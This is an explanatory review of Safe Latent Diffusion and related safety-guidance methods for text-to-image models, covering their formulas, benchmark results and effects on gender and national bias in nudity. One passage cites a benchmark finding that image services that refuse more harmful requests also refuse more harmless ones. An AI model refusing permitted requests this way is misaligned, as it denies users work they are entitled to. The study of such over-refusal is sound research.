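# Safe Stable Diffusion and the effect of safety guidance on gender bias

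## What are safety-steered image models, and what counts as gender bias in them?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Safety-steered image models steer each picture away from nudity, violence and other unsafe content as they generate it. The best known is Safe Stable Diffusion, which combines Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models, with a steering method called Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). Stable Diffusion and SLD both date from 2022.

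Making an image model safer may also make it fairer to women and men. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*, a survey by Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), lists Safe Stable Diffusion among the least biased of the 26 models in the Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models (HEIM), a large 2023 comparison. How much that result means depends on the definition of "gender bias". Researchers use the phrase for several things, and a model can improve on one of them while getting worse on another.

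### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe its three parts. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a much smaller set of numbers and can expand those numbers back into a picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. It usually comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The third part is the denoising network, which sits between the other two. Developers train it by adding random noise to a compressed picture and adjusting the network until it can predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption.

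Generation starts from random noise. At each step the network predicts what to remove from the unfinished picture, and the software subtracts this noise estimate. After a few dozen steps a clean picture remains in compressed form, and the autoencoder expands it. The same prompt gives a different picture when the starting noise changes, so bias has to be measured by counting over many images.

Pictures generated this way follow their prompts only loosely, and the standard remedy is classifier-free guidance. At every step, the software computes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The difference between them is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture. The software multiplies this difference, commonly by 7.5, and adds it to the empty-prompt estimate. This exaggerates whatever the model associates with the prompt. If most training pictures of nurses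 showed women, "nurse" pulls the picture towards a woman as well as a uniform, and guidance can strengthen both pulls. SLD extends this method with a third estimate, computed from a written list of unsafe concepts, and uses it to steer the picture away from those concepts.

### Four places to intervene

Developers can make an image model safer by changing the training data, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the generation process or the finished image. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) sort existing methods in roughly this way in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*.

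Filtering unsafe images out of the training data reduces unsafe output but doesn't eliminate it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on image collections that differed in their share of unsafe pictures, then generated 10,000 images from each version, nine tenths of them from prompts designed to provoke unsafe output. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, a classifier flagged 26.4% of the output. When none were, it flagged 16.6%. The team, which includes two of SLD's creators, suspects that the model can combine harmless elements into unsafe scenes. On ordinary prompts, every version produced about 1% unsafe images.

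Concept erasure changes the model's weights instead. In its usual form, developers briefly retrain the model until its noise estimate for, say, "nudity" matches its estimate for something harmless, such as an empty prompt. This can damage other concepts. When Bui and colleagues erased one dog breed, the English springer, the model also lost much of its ability to draw related breeds, though it could still draw most unrelated objects. Erasing "nudity" did little damage to the objects in their test set, but that set consisted of dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. It didn't include people, presumably the concept closest to nudity.

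Safety guidance changes the generation process but not the model's weights. SLD and SAFREE both use this approach, and neither needs retraining. SAFREE edits the numerical form of the prompt. According to *When Safety Collides* (2026), a weakness of such methods is that they tend to combine all kinds of harm into one string of keywords and ignore how the categories interact.

Lastly, a safety checker can inspect the finished image. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with one that turns explicit images black (*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025). Commercial services often screen the prompt as well, but screening can block harmless requests too. Among the five models in *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of needless refusals, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898.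 This is what one would expect, though five models is a small sample.

### Three meanings of gender bias

The most common measure is gender share, the proportion of generated people who look like women when the prompt names no gender. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) measures it for Stable Diffusion 1.4 across 62 occupations, with four prompt wordings and 500 images for each combination. The model is outdated, but most research on SLD builds on versions 1.4 and 1.5, so its gender shares are the baseline. The table gives the percentage of women in the generated images for five of the occupations, next to the percentage in a sample of training images whose captions mention the occupation.

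| Occupation | Training images | "Photo of the face of" | "Portrait photo of" | "Photo of … smiling" | "Photo of … at work" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | 88.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Firefighter | 14.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 3.2 |
| Doctor | 40.8 | 33.7 | 3.8 | 14.6 | 57.6 |
| Surgeon | 30.2 | 82.5 | 15.6 | 67.6 | 82.5 |
| Teacher | 63.0 | 75.8 | 55.7 | 94.0 | 88.0 |

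The model draws nurses as women whatever the wording of the prompt. For doctors, changing "portrait photo" to "at work" raises the share of women from 4% to 58%, so no single number describes how the model draws them, and a study that used only one template could get very different results depending on which one it chose. The results for surgeons go against the stereotype in three of the four wordings.

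The size of the bias also depends on what the images are compared with. Seshadri and colleagues count any distance from an even split as bias, so images that show every nurse as a woman are 50 points off. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, also compare images with the US workforce, where 87% of registered nurses are women, and the same images are only 13 points off by that standard. Seshadri and colleagues also compared the model's images with its training data and at first found them 12.6 points more skewed on average. Much of that gap arose because the training captions often name a gender when it is the unexpected one ("female mechanic"). When Seshadri and colleagues used only captions that resembled the prompts and named no gender, the gap shrank to 4.4 points.

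Gendered depiction, as distinct from gender share, is how men and women look when they appear in an image. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025) compares images from sets of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a person, a woman or a man. The researchers detected the objects in each image and scored them from 0 (only with women) to 1 (only with men). In Stable Diffusion 2.0, suits scored 0.96 to 0.98 and bikini tops 0.01 to 0.05. The researchers note that some of these differences are harmless. Safety methods act most directly on sexualised depiction. Counting gender share would not detect this bias, because a model could produce equal numbers of male and female doctors but show only the women undressed.

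The third meaning is unequal service, where requests for one gender fail more often than requests for the other. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba, for "a woman mover helping with relocation", and every image they sampled showed a man. In scenes where the model's default was most strongly stereotyped, requests that matched the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 54% for requests that contradicted it. Those percentages cover stereotypes of every type, including race, age and religion; 370 of the benchmark's 1,831 scenes concern gender. The benchmark includes only scenes where Qwen-Image's images already leaned towards the stereotype, so the figures describe hard cases rather than everyday use.

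Depending on which of these measures is used, the same filter can treat women worse than men, about the same, or better. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tests a filter at Google that blocks the most sexually explicit 5% of a model's output. When prompts named no gender, the filter blocked 4.8% of the images showing women and 3.1% of those showing men. When prompts named a gender, the rates were 3.6% for women and 3.7% for men. On matched pairs of prompts, such as one for a female doctor and one for a male doctor in the same scene, the filter blocked 1.2% of the images of women and 2.4% of those of men.

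A filter can make a model's pictures of women less sexualised on average while also reducing women's share of the output. Suppose a model draws 500 women and 500 men, and the filter blocks them at the rates for prompts that don't specify a gender. It leaves 476 women and about 485 men, so women's share falls by less than half a percentage point. The drop would be larger with a stricter filter or a more sexualised model. Steering during generation produces a different picture where a filter would leave none, and only measurement can establish whether that picture still shows a woman.

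### How software assigns a gender

Labeling hundreds of thousands of images by hand is impractical, so most studies use software. With CLIP, which HEIM uses, the software compares each image with two sentences, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and assigns the label of the closer match. Wu and colleagues list the alternatives: classifiers that look only at faces, models that answer questions about an image, and human annotators.

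Seshadri and colleagues kept only pictures with a single detectable face and a CLIP confidence of at least 0.9, then had seven people label 200 images. CLIP agreed with the majority label 98% of the time, which is good evidence that it classifies clear pictures as people do. The labels don't measure gender identity, which a generated person does not have, and the two categories exclude people who look like neither. Using CLIP is also somewhat circular, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder and the two models may share associations.

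Unclear images are also a problem because they are usually left out of the count. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) describes one such rule, which excludes any image without a clearly identifiable man or woman, and the whole prompt if fewer than 100 of its 200 images remain. For FLUX, a newer open model, 1,149 of 1,405 prompts about activities met this threshold. A safety method that blurs faces or removes people would change which images are counted, and could shift the measured gender share without changing how the model draws anyone.

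Researchers usually measure nudity with NudeNet, a detector that marks exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. They count the images in which a score passes some threshold. NudeNet has separate labels for female and male breasts, so its measurement of nudity already includes a judgement about gender.

### What audits find in current models

Newer models remain skewed, though not all in the same direction. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 1,600 images from each of two commercial systems with prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced 93.7% women, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced 70.6% men. Wording matters as much as it did in 2022. GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" and women 72.5% of the time for "someone". *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) also reports systematic gender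 and ethnicity bias across five models, including Midjourney v6.1, DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1-dev.

Gupta and Brown compared four generations of Stable Diffusion itself, using 2,000 images of people at work from each. Men made up 77.0% of the people in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. These percentages may be unreliable, because Gupta and Brown report that at least 76% of teachers in version 1.5 were men, whereas Seshadri and colleagues found 58% to 87% women in the same model. The prompts are not identical, but both sets include a photograph of a teacher "at work", and wording alone seems unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The labelling is a more likely cause. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program trained mainly on real photographs, and one author checked its labels on 50 images, of which 48 matched. The trend across generations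 is probably more reliable than the individual percentages, provided DeepFace makes similar mistakes on each generation.

Image models do not seem to become less stereotyped as they improve. Dai and colleagues compared four models on the scenes in IMPLICIT-Bench, and GPT Image 2 matched the neutral prompt in 99.6% of its images but had the most stereotyped defaults. Newer models are not necessarily safer either. Friedrich and colleagues found that, across 17 openly available models released between October 2022 and early 2026, the share of unsafe images on their test prompts rose by about six percentage points a year.

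## How does Safe Latent Diffusion steer an image away from unsafe content?

Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third noise estimate, for a list of unsafe concepts, to classifier-free guidance. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues take this estimate from Stable Diffusion itself, so the method needs no separate classifier.

SLD can only steer away from content that the model learned about in training, such as nudity and violence, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing every unsafe picture from the training data. Stable Diffusion 2.0 seems to have learned enough for SLD to work despite filtering. Its developers removed sexual images from the diffusion model's training data but used a text encoder trained without that filter. Schramowski and colleagues found that, on prompts likely to produce sexual content, SLD at full strength cut the share of inappropriate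 images from 29% to 5%.

### Three noise estimates

At each step, the network produces three noise estimates: $\epsilon_\varnothing$ for an empty prompt, $\epsilon_p$ for the user's prompt and $\epsilon_S$ for the unsafe-concept text. Computing $\epsilon_S$ increases the network's computation by about half.

The unsafe-concept text is a list of twenty terms, modelled on the content policies of services such as DALL-E. It covers hate and harassment, violence and cruelty, weapons, blood, suicide, sexual content and nudity, child abuse, drug use, theft and vandalism. No term names a gender. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the list in the released software begins with the words "an image showing", and the software returns the active list with every generated image. The text encoder turns the list into one input, so the model produces a single estimate for all twenty terms.

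In these symbols, plain classifier-free guidance with a guidance scale of $s_g$ is:

$$\epsilon_\varnothing + s_g\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

SLD subtracts a safety term, $\gamma$, inside the bracket:

$$\epsilon_\varnothing + s_g\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The difference $\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing$ is the direction in which the unsafe text shifts the image, and $\mu$ sets how much of that shift to subtract. The shift includes everything the model associates with the list. If the model associates nudity mostly with women, subtracting the shift could move the image away from women as well as from bare skin. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge more generally that what the model treats as inappropriate may reflect the attitudes of the social groups represented in its training data.

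### Which parts of the picture change

If the software subtracted the whole unsafe pull everywhere, it would alter harmless parts of the picture too. SLD therefore sets $\mu$ separately for each number in the compressed picture. A standard 512-pixel square has 16,384 of them. The rule for each number is:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1, |\phi|) & \text{if } \epsilon_p - \epsilon_S < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \phi = s_S\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S)$$

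Here $\lambda$ is the threshold and $s_S$ is the safety scale. When the prompt's estimate exceeds the unsafe estimate by at least $\lambda$, the software leaves that number unchanged. Otherwise it subtracts some or all of the shift toward unsafe content.

The published formula and the pseudo-code in the paper's appendix both have $\max(1, |\phi|)$ where the formula here has $\min(1, |\phi|)$. Read literally, that would make 1 the smallest possible correction and set no upper limit. But Schramowski and colleagues write that they clip the factor to avoid visual artifacts, and that a larger safety scale merely brings more of the values up to 1. MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of the pipeline in Hugging Face's Diffusers library, also caps the factor at 1. The printed "max" is almost certainly a slip. It may come from the code, where the argument that sets the upper limit is named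 "max".

For example, the estimates for one number in the picture might be 0.10 with the empty prompt, 0.30 with the user's prompt and 0.29 with the unsafe text. At the usual guidance scale of 7.5, plain guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 1.60. SLD is meant to correct cases like this, where the user's prompt and the unsafe text raise the estimate by almost the same amount.

SLD's Strong setting has a threshold of 0.025 and a safety scale of 2,000. The prompt's estimate is only 0.01 above the unsafe one, less than the threshold, so the correction applies. $|\phi|$ is 2,000 × 0.01 = 20, which the cap reduces to 1, so the safety term is the whole unsafe pull, 0.29 − 0.10 = 0.19. The result is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.19) = 0.175, so the prompt has almost no influence left on this number. With the formula as printed, $\mu$ would be 20 and the result would be −26.9, far outside any sensible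 range.

The Weak setting has a threshold of 0. Since 0.01 isn't below 0, the correction doesn't apply and the number stays at 1.60. The Medium setting has a threshold of 0.01, and 0.01 isn't below that either, so the number also stays at 1.60.

The rule compares signed numbers, so it can treat mirror-image cases differently. If all three estimates change sign, to −0.10, −0.30 and −0.29, the prompt's estimate is now 0.01 below the unsafe one. Even Weak then applies the full correction, and the result is −0.175 instead of −1.60. There is no obvious reason for this difference, since a positive noise value is no more unsafe than a negative one. Weak also corrects more than its threshold of zero suggests. If the prompt's estimates fall above and below the unsafe ones about equally often, it corrects around half of the numbers in the picture. This selection is cruder than Schramowski and colleagues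 suggest when they describe the threshold as a boundary between appropriate and inappropriate content.

The safety scale matters less than its large values suggest, because in practice the correction is mostly either off or at full strength. At a scale of 2,000, it reaches full strength once the prompt and unsafe estimates differ by 0.0005, and at a scale of 200, once they differ by 0.005.

### Warm-up, momentum and the four settings

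Two further parameters control how the correction changes over the roughly 50 steps of generation. One sets the length of a warm-up period, during which the software computes the safety term but doesn't apply it. The early steps determine the overall composition, so a long warm-up keeps the picture close to what the user would have got without SLD.

Momentum makes the correction stronger when it keeps pointing the same way. The software maintains a running average of past safety terms, $\nu$, and adds a fraction of it to each new one:

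$$\gamma_t = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing) + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1 - \beta_m)\,\gamma_t$$

The average starts at zero and builds up during the warm-up. It is meant to remove unsafe content that fills a large part of the picture, particularly content that formed before the correction began.

Its effect can be large. If the three estimates in the worked example stayed the same at every step, which real estimates would not, the safety term under Strong would already be 1.68 times its original size at the first step where it applies. The result would be about −0.79 instead of 0.175, so Strong would reverse the prompt's pull on this number rather than just cancel it. Over later steps, the safety term would approach double its original size.

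Schramowski and colleagues combine these parameters into four settings.

| Setting | First step with steering | Safety scale ($s_S$) | Threshold ($\lambda$) | Momentum scale ($s_m$) | Momentum decay ($\beta_m$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

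Medium is what a user gets without choosing a setting, since MindSpore Lab's default values match it.

The Weak setting starts at step 15, when much of the composition already exists, and has no momentum. According to Schramowski and colleagues, it usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries, and it may leave nudity in an oil painting. If the original image contains a nude figure, Medium tends to add something like a bikini, and Strong and Max add progressively more clothing, up to something like a dress.

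Max starts at step 0, before the image has a composition to preserve, so it can change much more than clothing. Whether a figure looks like a man or a woman is probably settled fairly early, along with its pose and outline. If so, Weak would mostly add clothes to a figure whose apparent gender was already fixed, while Max could produce a different person. Schramowski and colleagues did not test this.

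Max's threshold of 1.0 lets the correction reach almost every number in the picture, which makes Max resemble a much older technique, the negative prompt. A negative prompt is a text that describes what the user doesn't want, and the software uses it in place of the empty prompt. With the unsafe list as the negative prompt, guidance becomes $\epsilon_S + s_g(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S)$. When $\mu$ is 1 everywhere, SLD without momentum simplifies to $\epsilon_\varnothing + s_g(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S)$. The formulas differ only in the estimate they start from, and in the worked example they give 0.365 and 0.175. Schramowski and colleagues also observe that Max often behaves like a negative prompt, but they prefer SLD because it offers finer control and leaves the negative prompt free for the user's own purposes.

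### How much unsafe content it removes

To test SLD, Schramowski and colleagues built a set of prompts, Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). They chose 26 keywords for seven kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword they took up to 250 prompts from Lexica, a site that collects images and prompts from Stable Diffusion users. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts, most of which look innocuous. Only 1.5% were toxic according to an automatic toxicity score, and the score correlated weakly (0.22) with how often a prompt produced inappropriate images. A filter for offensive words would therefore have missed most of the prompts that led to such images.

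The team generated ten images for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and with each setting of SLD, then checked them with two classifiers. Q16, which Schramowski had also helped develop, detects inappropriate content in general. It was trained on pictures that people in the United States had rated on a five-point scale from immoral to moral. Those pictures included almost no explicit nudity, so the team also used NudeNet and counted an image as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it.

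| Version | All I2P prompts | Sexual prompts | Violence prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Negative prompt | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| SLD Weak | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| SLD Medium | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| SLD Strong | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| SLD Max | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The share of inappropriate images falls with each stronger setting, from 0.39 without SLD to 0.09 at Max. A negative prompt gives 0.18, about the same as Medium. Max and a negative prompt are very similar algebraically, so momentum is the most likely explanation for the gap between them. Schramowski and colleagues illustrate the effect of momentum with example pictures but don't report the share for Max without it.

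The reduction varies by category. Max cuts flagged images by 83% for sexual prompts, the largest proportional drop of the seven categories, and by 67% for violence, the smallest. Weak has the same order, with drops of 34% and 16%. SLD therefore suppresses sexual content most, even though only a few of the twenty terms in the unsafe list refer to it.

The scores for the stronger settings are probably too high, because Q16 flags many harmless pictures. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the false-positive rate roughly equals Max's score, which would mean that most of the images flagged under Max are harmless. If the rate is 9% and the classifiers miss no unsafe images, the true shares of unsafe images would be about 33% for Stable Diffusion, 22% for Weak, 11% for Medium, 4% for Strong and close to zero for Max. This correction is crude, but it suggests that the raw scores understate how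 well Strong works.

Averages also don't show how bad the worst prompts are. Someone who tries 25 I2P prompts with plain Stable Diffusion can expect at least one to produce a batch in which 96% of the images are inappropriate. The figure is 72% with the Strong setting and 60% with Max. False positives inflate these figures too, and by more than they inflate the averages, because each figure describes only the worst of 25 batches.

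Schramowski and colleagues used NudeNet to flag only exposed genitalia as inappropriate and deliberately let other provocative images pass. A picture of a woman in lingerie, in a sexual pose, would count as safe unless Q16 flagged it. The I2P results are therefore good evidence about explicit nudity but much weaker evidence about sexualised depiction. The team compared nudity between countries in a separate test, but they did not count how many women and men the model drew in either test.

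### What it does to image quality

Schramowski and colleagues conclude that SLD has "no adverse effect on overall image quality or text alignment". They tested this automatically and by asking people.

The team measured image quality automatically with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the visual features of a large set of generated images with those of real photographs. They used 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For text alignment, they used CLIP to measure the distance between each image and its prompt. Lower scores are better on both measures.

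For the human study, the team generated ten images for each prompt in DrawBench, a standard set of test prompts. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared each pair of images, one made with SLD and one without, and chose the better one or said they had no preference.

| Version | FID | CLIP distance | SLD image better or equal in quality | SLD image better or equal in matching the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
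| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 14.43 | 0.75 | – | – |
| SLD Weak | 15.81 | 0.75 | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| SLD Medium | 16.90 | 0.75 | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| SLD Strong | 18.28 | 0.76 | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| SLD Max | 18.76 | 0.76 | 63.6% | 60.6% |

FID rises at every setting and is 30% higher at Max than without SLD. Schramowski and colleagues call the increase slight and correctly point out that FID doesn't always match people's preferences. But the human results are less favourable than they look, because indifference counts as a success for SLD. Picking one of the three answers at random would give "better or equal" 67% of the time, more than SLD achieved at any setting. At Max, 36% of the judgements on quality favoured the original image, so SLD's images were preferred more often only if fewer than about 27% of judgements were indifferent.

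Schramowski and colleagues report that workers moved from indifference towards preferring the SLD images as the guidance got stronger. They attribute this to SLD producing more cheerful pictures, such as happy pets, when it steers away from suffering and cruelty. This seems plausible, but it is also a sign that SLD alters pictures that had nothing wrong with them.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) later reported worse results for SLD on ordinary COCO prompts. FID rose from 25.04 to 36.47, and the CLIP score, for which higher is better, fell from 31.38 to 29.28. The absolute FID values aren't comparable with the earlier ones because this test used 10,000 images and a different sampling procedure, but an increase of 11 points is hard to reconcile with "no adverse effect". The safest conclusion is that SLD's images remain usable and people often don't mind the difference, but the method does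 change ordinary pictures.

None of these measures would detect a change in the proportion of men and women in the images, because pictures of a male nurse and a female nurse both satisfy the prompt "a nurse" and both can look realistic.

### Newer ways to steer during generation

SLD applies the same settings to every prompt, whether or not unsafe content is forming in the image. Several newer methods first try to determine whether a correction is needed.

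Test-Time Scaling for Safety (T2S2), described in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026), checks the image while it is being generated. At any step, the software can estimate roughly what the finished image will look like. It uses CLIP to compare this estimate with a library of prohibited concepts. If the similarity passes a threshold, the software slightly adjusts the numerical form of the prompt to reduce the similarity, then starts again from the same initial noise. It repeats this for up to three rounds in the Medium version and five in the High version. Ordinary prompts rarely trigger these extra rounds, so they take about 1.8 to 1.9 seconds per image regardless of the limit.

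Sakurai and colleagues compared T2S2 with SLD and SAFREE on the I2P prompts. The table shows the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety method | 9.7 | 5.9 |
| SLD Medium | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| SLD Strong | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| SLD Max | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| SAFREE | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| T2S2 Medium | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| T2S2 High | 3.2 | 2.6 |

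The starting figure of 9.7% is much lower than the 39% that Schramowski and colleagues found because it covers only nudity, and most I2P prompts concern something else. Surprisingly, SLD's Max setting removes only 45% of the detected nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, whereas in the original study it removed 83% of the flagged images for sexual prompts. The definition of nudity may explain part of this difference. If Sakurai and colleagues counted body parts other than genitalia as nudity, SLD may be better at removing the most explicit nudity than partial nudity.

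On the newer model, SLD Max and T2S2 High are nearly equal, at 2.8% and 2.6%. But T2S2 High, which intervenes only when it detects a problem, does much less damage to harmless images. Its FID on COCO prompts is 6.03, against 37.86 for SLD Max.

T2S2 should also have less effect on gender share. If a prompt for a doctor produces nothing that resembles a prohibited concept, T2S2 does not change the image. Its weak point is the detector, CLIP. Sakurai and colleagues note that CLIP's judgements can be ambiguous and that strong corrections may suppress harmless attributes. If CLIP rated clothed women as closer to "nudity" than clothed men, T2S2 would redraw women more often.

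*Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of an unwanted concept is present without a separate classifier. It compares distances between the same three noise estimates that SLD uses. If the prompt's estimate is much closer to the unwanted concept's estimate than to the empty prompt's, the concept is probably present. For the single number in the worked example, the squared distance is 0.0001 to the unwanted concept's estimate and 0.04 to the empty prompt's, which points clearly to the unwanted concept. SLD decides separately for each number, but this method sums the evidence over the whole picture, adds evidence from earlier steps, and makes one decision per step. It makes the smallest correction that brings the total below a chosen limit, or none if the total is already below it.

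Choi and colleagues tested how well several methods remove nudity when prompts are designed to defeat safety measures. Their own method allowed less nudity than any setting of SLD on all six sets of prompts, and less than every other method on five. A plain negative prompt also did better than SLD Max, the reverse of what Schramowski and colleagues found with ordinary users' prompts. The negative prompt contained only sexual terms, so the comparison would favour it if SLD ran with its standard list, which spreads its effect over violence, theft and much else.

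*Decoupled Safety Control* describes an addition to existing safety methods such as SLD and SAFREE. At every step, the addition measures how strongly the current evidence supports a correction and how much that correction would interfere with the harmless part of the prompt. It then suppresses the unsafe content, applies a more cautious correction, or adds nothing to the existing method. On CoPro, a collection of prompts in seven unsafe categories, 12.0% of the images for sexual prompts counted as inappropriate without any safety method. SLD reduced this to 7.8% alone and to 6.7% with the addition. The gain was larger for SAFREE, from 8.5% to 4.5%. These figures cover inappropriate images in general, so they are not directly comparable with NudeNet's nudity rates.

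Many current models use a different design, the diffusion transformer, which processes the words of the prompt and the parts of the picture together. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a method for these models in *What Concepts Lie Within?* that measures how strongly each word activates different parts of the network. The method compares each word's pattern of activation with those of known risky and safe concepts, and weakens the influence of words that look risky. On prompts for sexual content, it lowered the share of risky images from 100% to 45.9% in FLUX and to 38.0% in Qwen-Image. These were hard cases, since every image was risky without the method, but a safeguard that still lets more than a third through is far from complete.

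The main results for T2S2, Concept Removal Guidance and Decoupled Safety Control don't include gender shares. They cover unsafe content, image quality and agreement with the prompt, much like the 2022 results from Schramowski and colleagues. Choi and colleagues state that their method doesn't address the biases and stereotypes that models inherit from their training data. Safe Text Embedding Guidance, a 2025 method, is an exception because its developers also ran an experiment on gender.

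## Does safety guidance make sexualised depiction less unequal?

Stable Diffusion produces much more female than male nudity, and it sexualises some nationalities more than others. SLD narrows both gaps. But researchers measured this by counting nude images and exposed body parts, not people, so it is unclear whether the women in SLD's images are more often clothed or there are fewer of them.

### Nudity by country

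Schramowski and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion for ethnic bias with the prompt "[country] body", as in "japanese body" or "nigerian body". The wording is deliberately ambiguous, since a web search for such a phrase might return lightly dressed people in a comparison of average bodies, or a national flag. They generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, with the same random seeds and settings, and used NudeNet to identify the images with exposed genitalia.

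| | Japan | Average of 50 countries | Gap (percentage points) | Japan relative to average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without SLD | over 75% | 35% | over 40 | over 2.1 times |
| SLD Strong | 12.0% | 9.25% | 2.75 | 1.3 times |

The relative gap is a better test of whether SLD reduces bias, because the absolute gap would shrink even if SLD cut nudity by the same proportion everywhere. Average nudity fell by 74%. The same cut would have left Japan at about 20%, but it ended at 12%, so SLD removed a larger share of the nudity where there was most of it. With only 100 images per country, the remaining gap of 2.75 points could easily be due to chance.

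Countries with more nudity before SLD still tended to have more afterwards. Schramowski and colleagues ranked the 50 countries by nudity with and without SLD and found a correlation of 0.52 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The true correlation is probably higher, since a typical country had only about nine nude images left and chance would shuffle the order. But a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences, which had become much smaller. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that SLD reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, which seems right.

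The bias comes at least partly from the training data. Schramowski and colleagues retrieved the 100 images closest to each phrase from the collection used to train Stable Diffusion. For Japan, over 90% of the images showed nudity, compared with an average of 22%, and Indonesia, Thailand and India were also among the five countries with the most nudity. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered sexual images out of its training data, produced nudity for 12% of the country prompts without SLD and 6% with it.

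The team chose this test because of the sexualised portrayal of Asian women, but they didn't record the gender of the people in the images. The fall in nudity for Japan could therefore mean that the model now draws Japanese women in clothes, or that it draws more men or more flags. In a July 2023 interview with *Computer Vision News*, Schramowski said that, for Asian women, they could completely avoid nudity only "if we moved strongly away from the text prompt".

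### Female and male body parts

In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted female and male nudity separately. They generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and recorded every exposed body part that NudeNet detected with a confidence of at least 0.6, so one image can contribute several detections.

| Body part | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SLD Medium | Reduction |
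| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Female breasts | 183 | 72 | 61% |
| Female genitalia | 21 | 5 | 76% |
| **Female total** | **204** | **77** | **62%** |
| Male breasts | 46 | 34 | 26% |
| Male genitalia | 10 | 3 | 70% |
| **Male total** | **56** | **37** | **34%** |
| Belly (no gender recorded) | 171 | 104 | 39% |
| Armpits (no gender recorded) | 129 | 99 | 23% |

Without SLD there were 3.6 female detections for every male one. With SLD there were 2.1, so female nudity still predominated but by less.

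Almost all of the difference between the two reductions comes from chests. Detections of genitalia fell by similar proportions for women and men, though the numbers are too small to compare precisely. SLD mostly left bare male chests alone, and many people wouldn't call those nudity. The fall from 3.6 to 2.1 therefore depends on treating a shirtless man and a topless woman as equivalent. Someone who considers only the woman nude would conclude that SLD removed most of the nudity of both sexes.

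Gong and colleagues see the uneven reduction as a shortcoming and call it "an erasure bias on female information". They attribute it to what Stable Diffusion has learned about the word "nudity". When they generated 60 images from that word alone, NudeNet found 89 female body parts and 1 male one. Their explanation mainly concerns concept erasure, but it plausibly applies to SLD too, since SLD's list of unsafe concepts includes "nudity" and "sexual".

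Most of the concept-erasure methods in the comparison showed the same uneven reduction. Concept ablation, for example, left 7 female detections and 19 male ones, reversing the original imbalance. The exception was Selective Amnesia, which left 48 female detections and 4 male ones.

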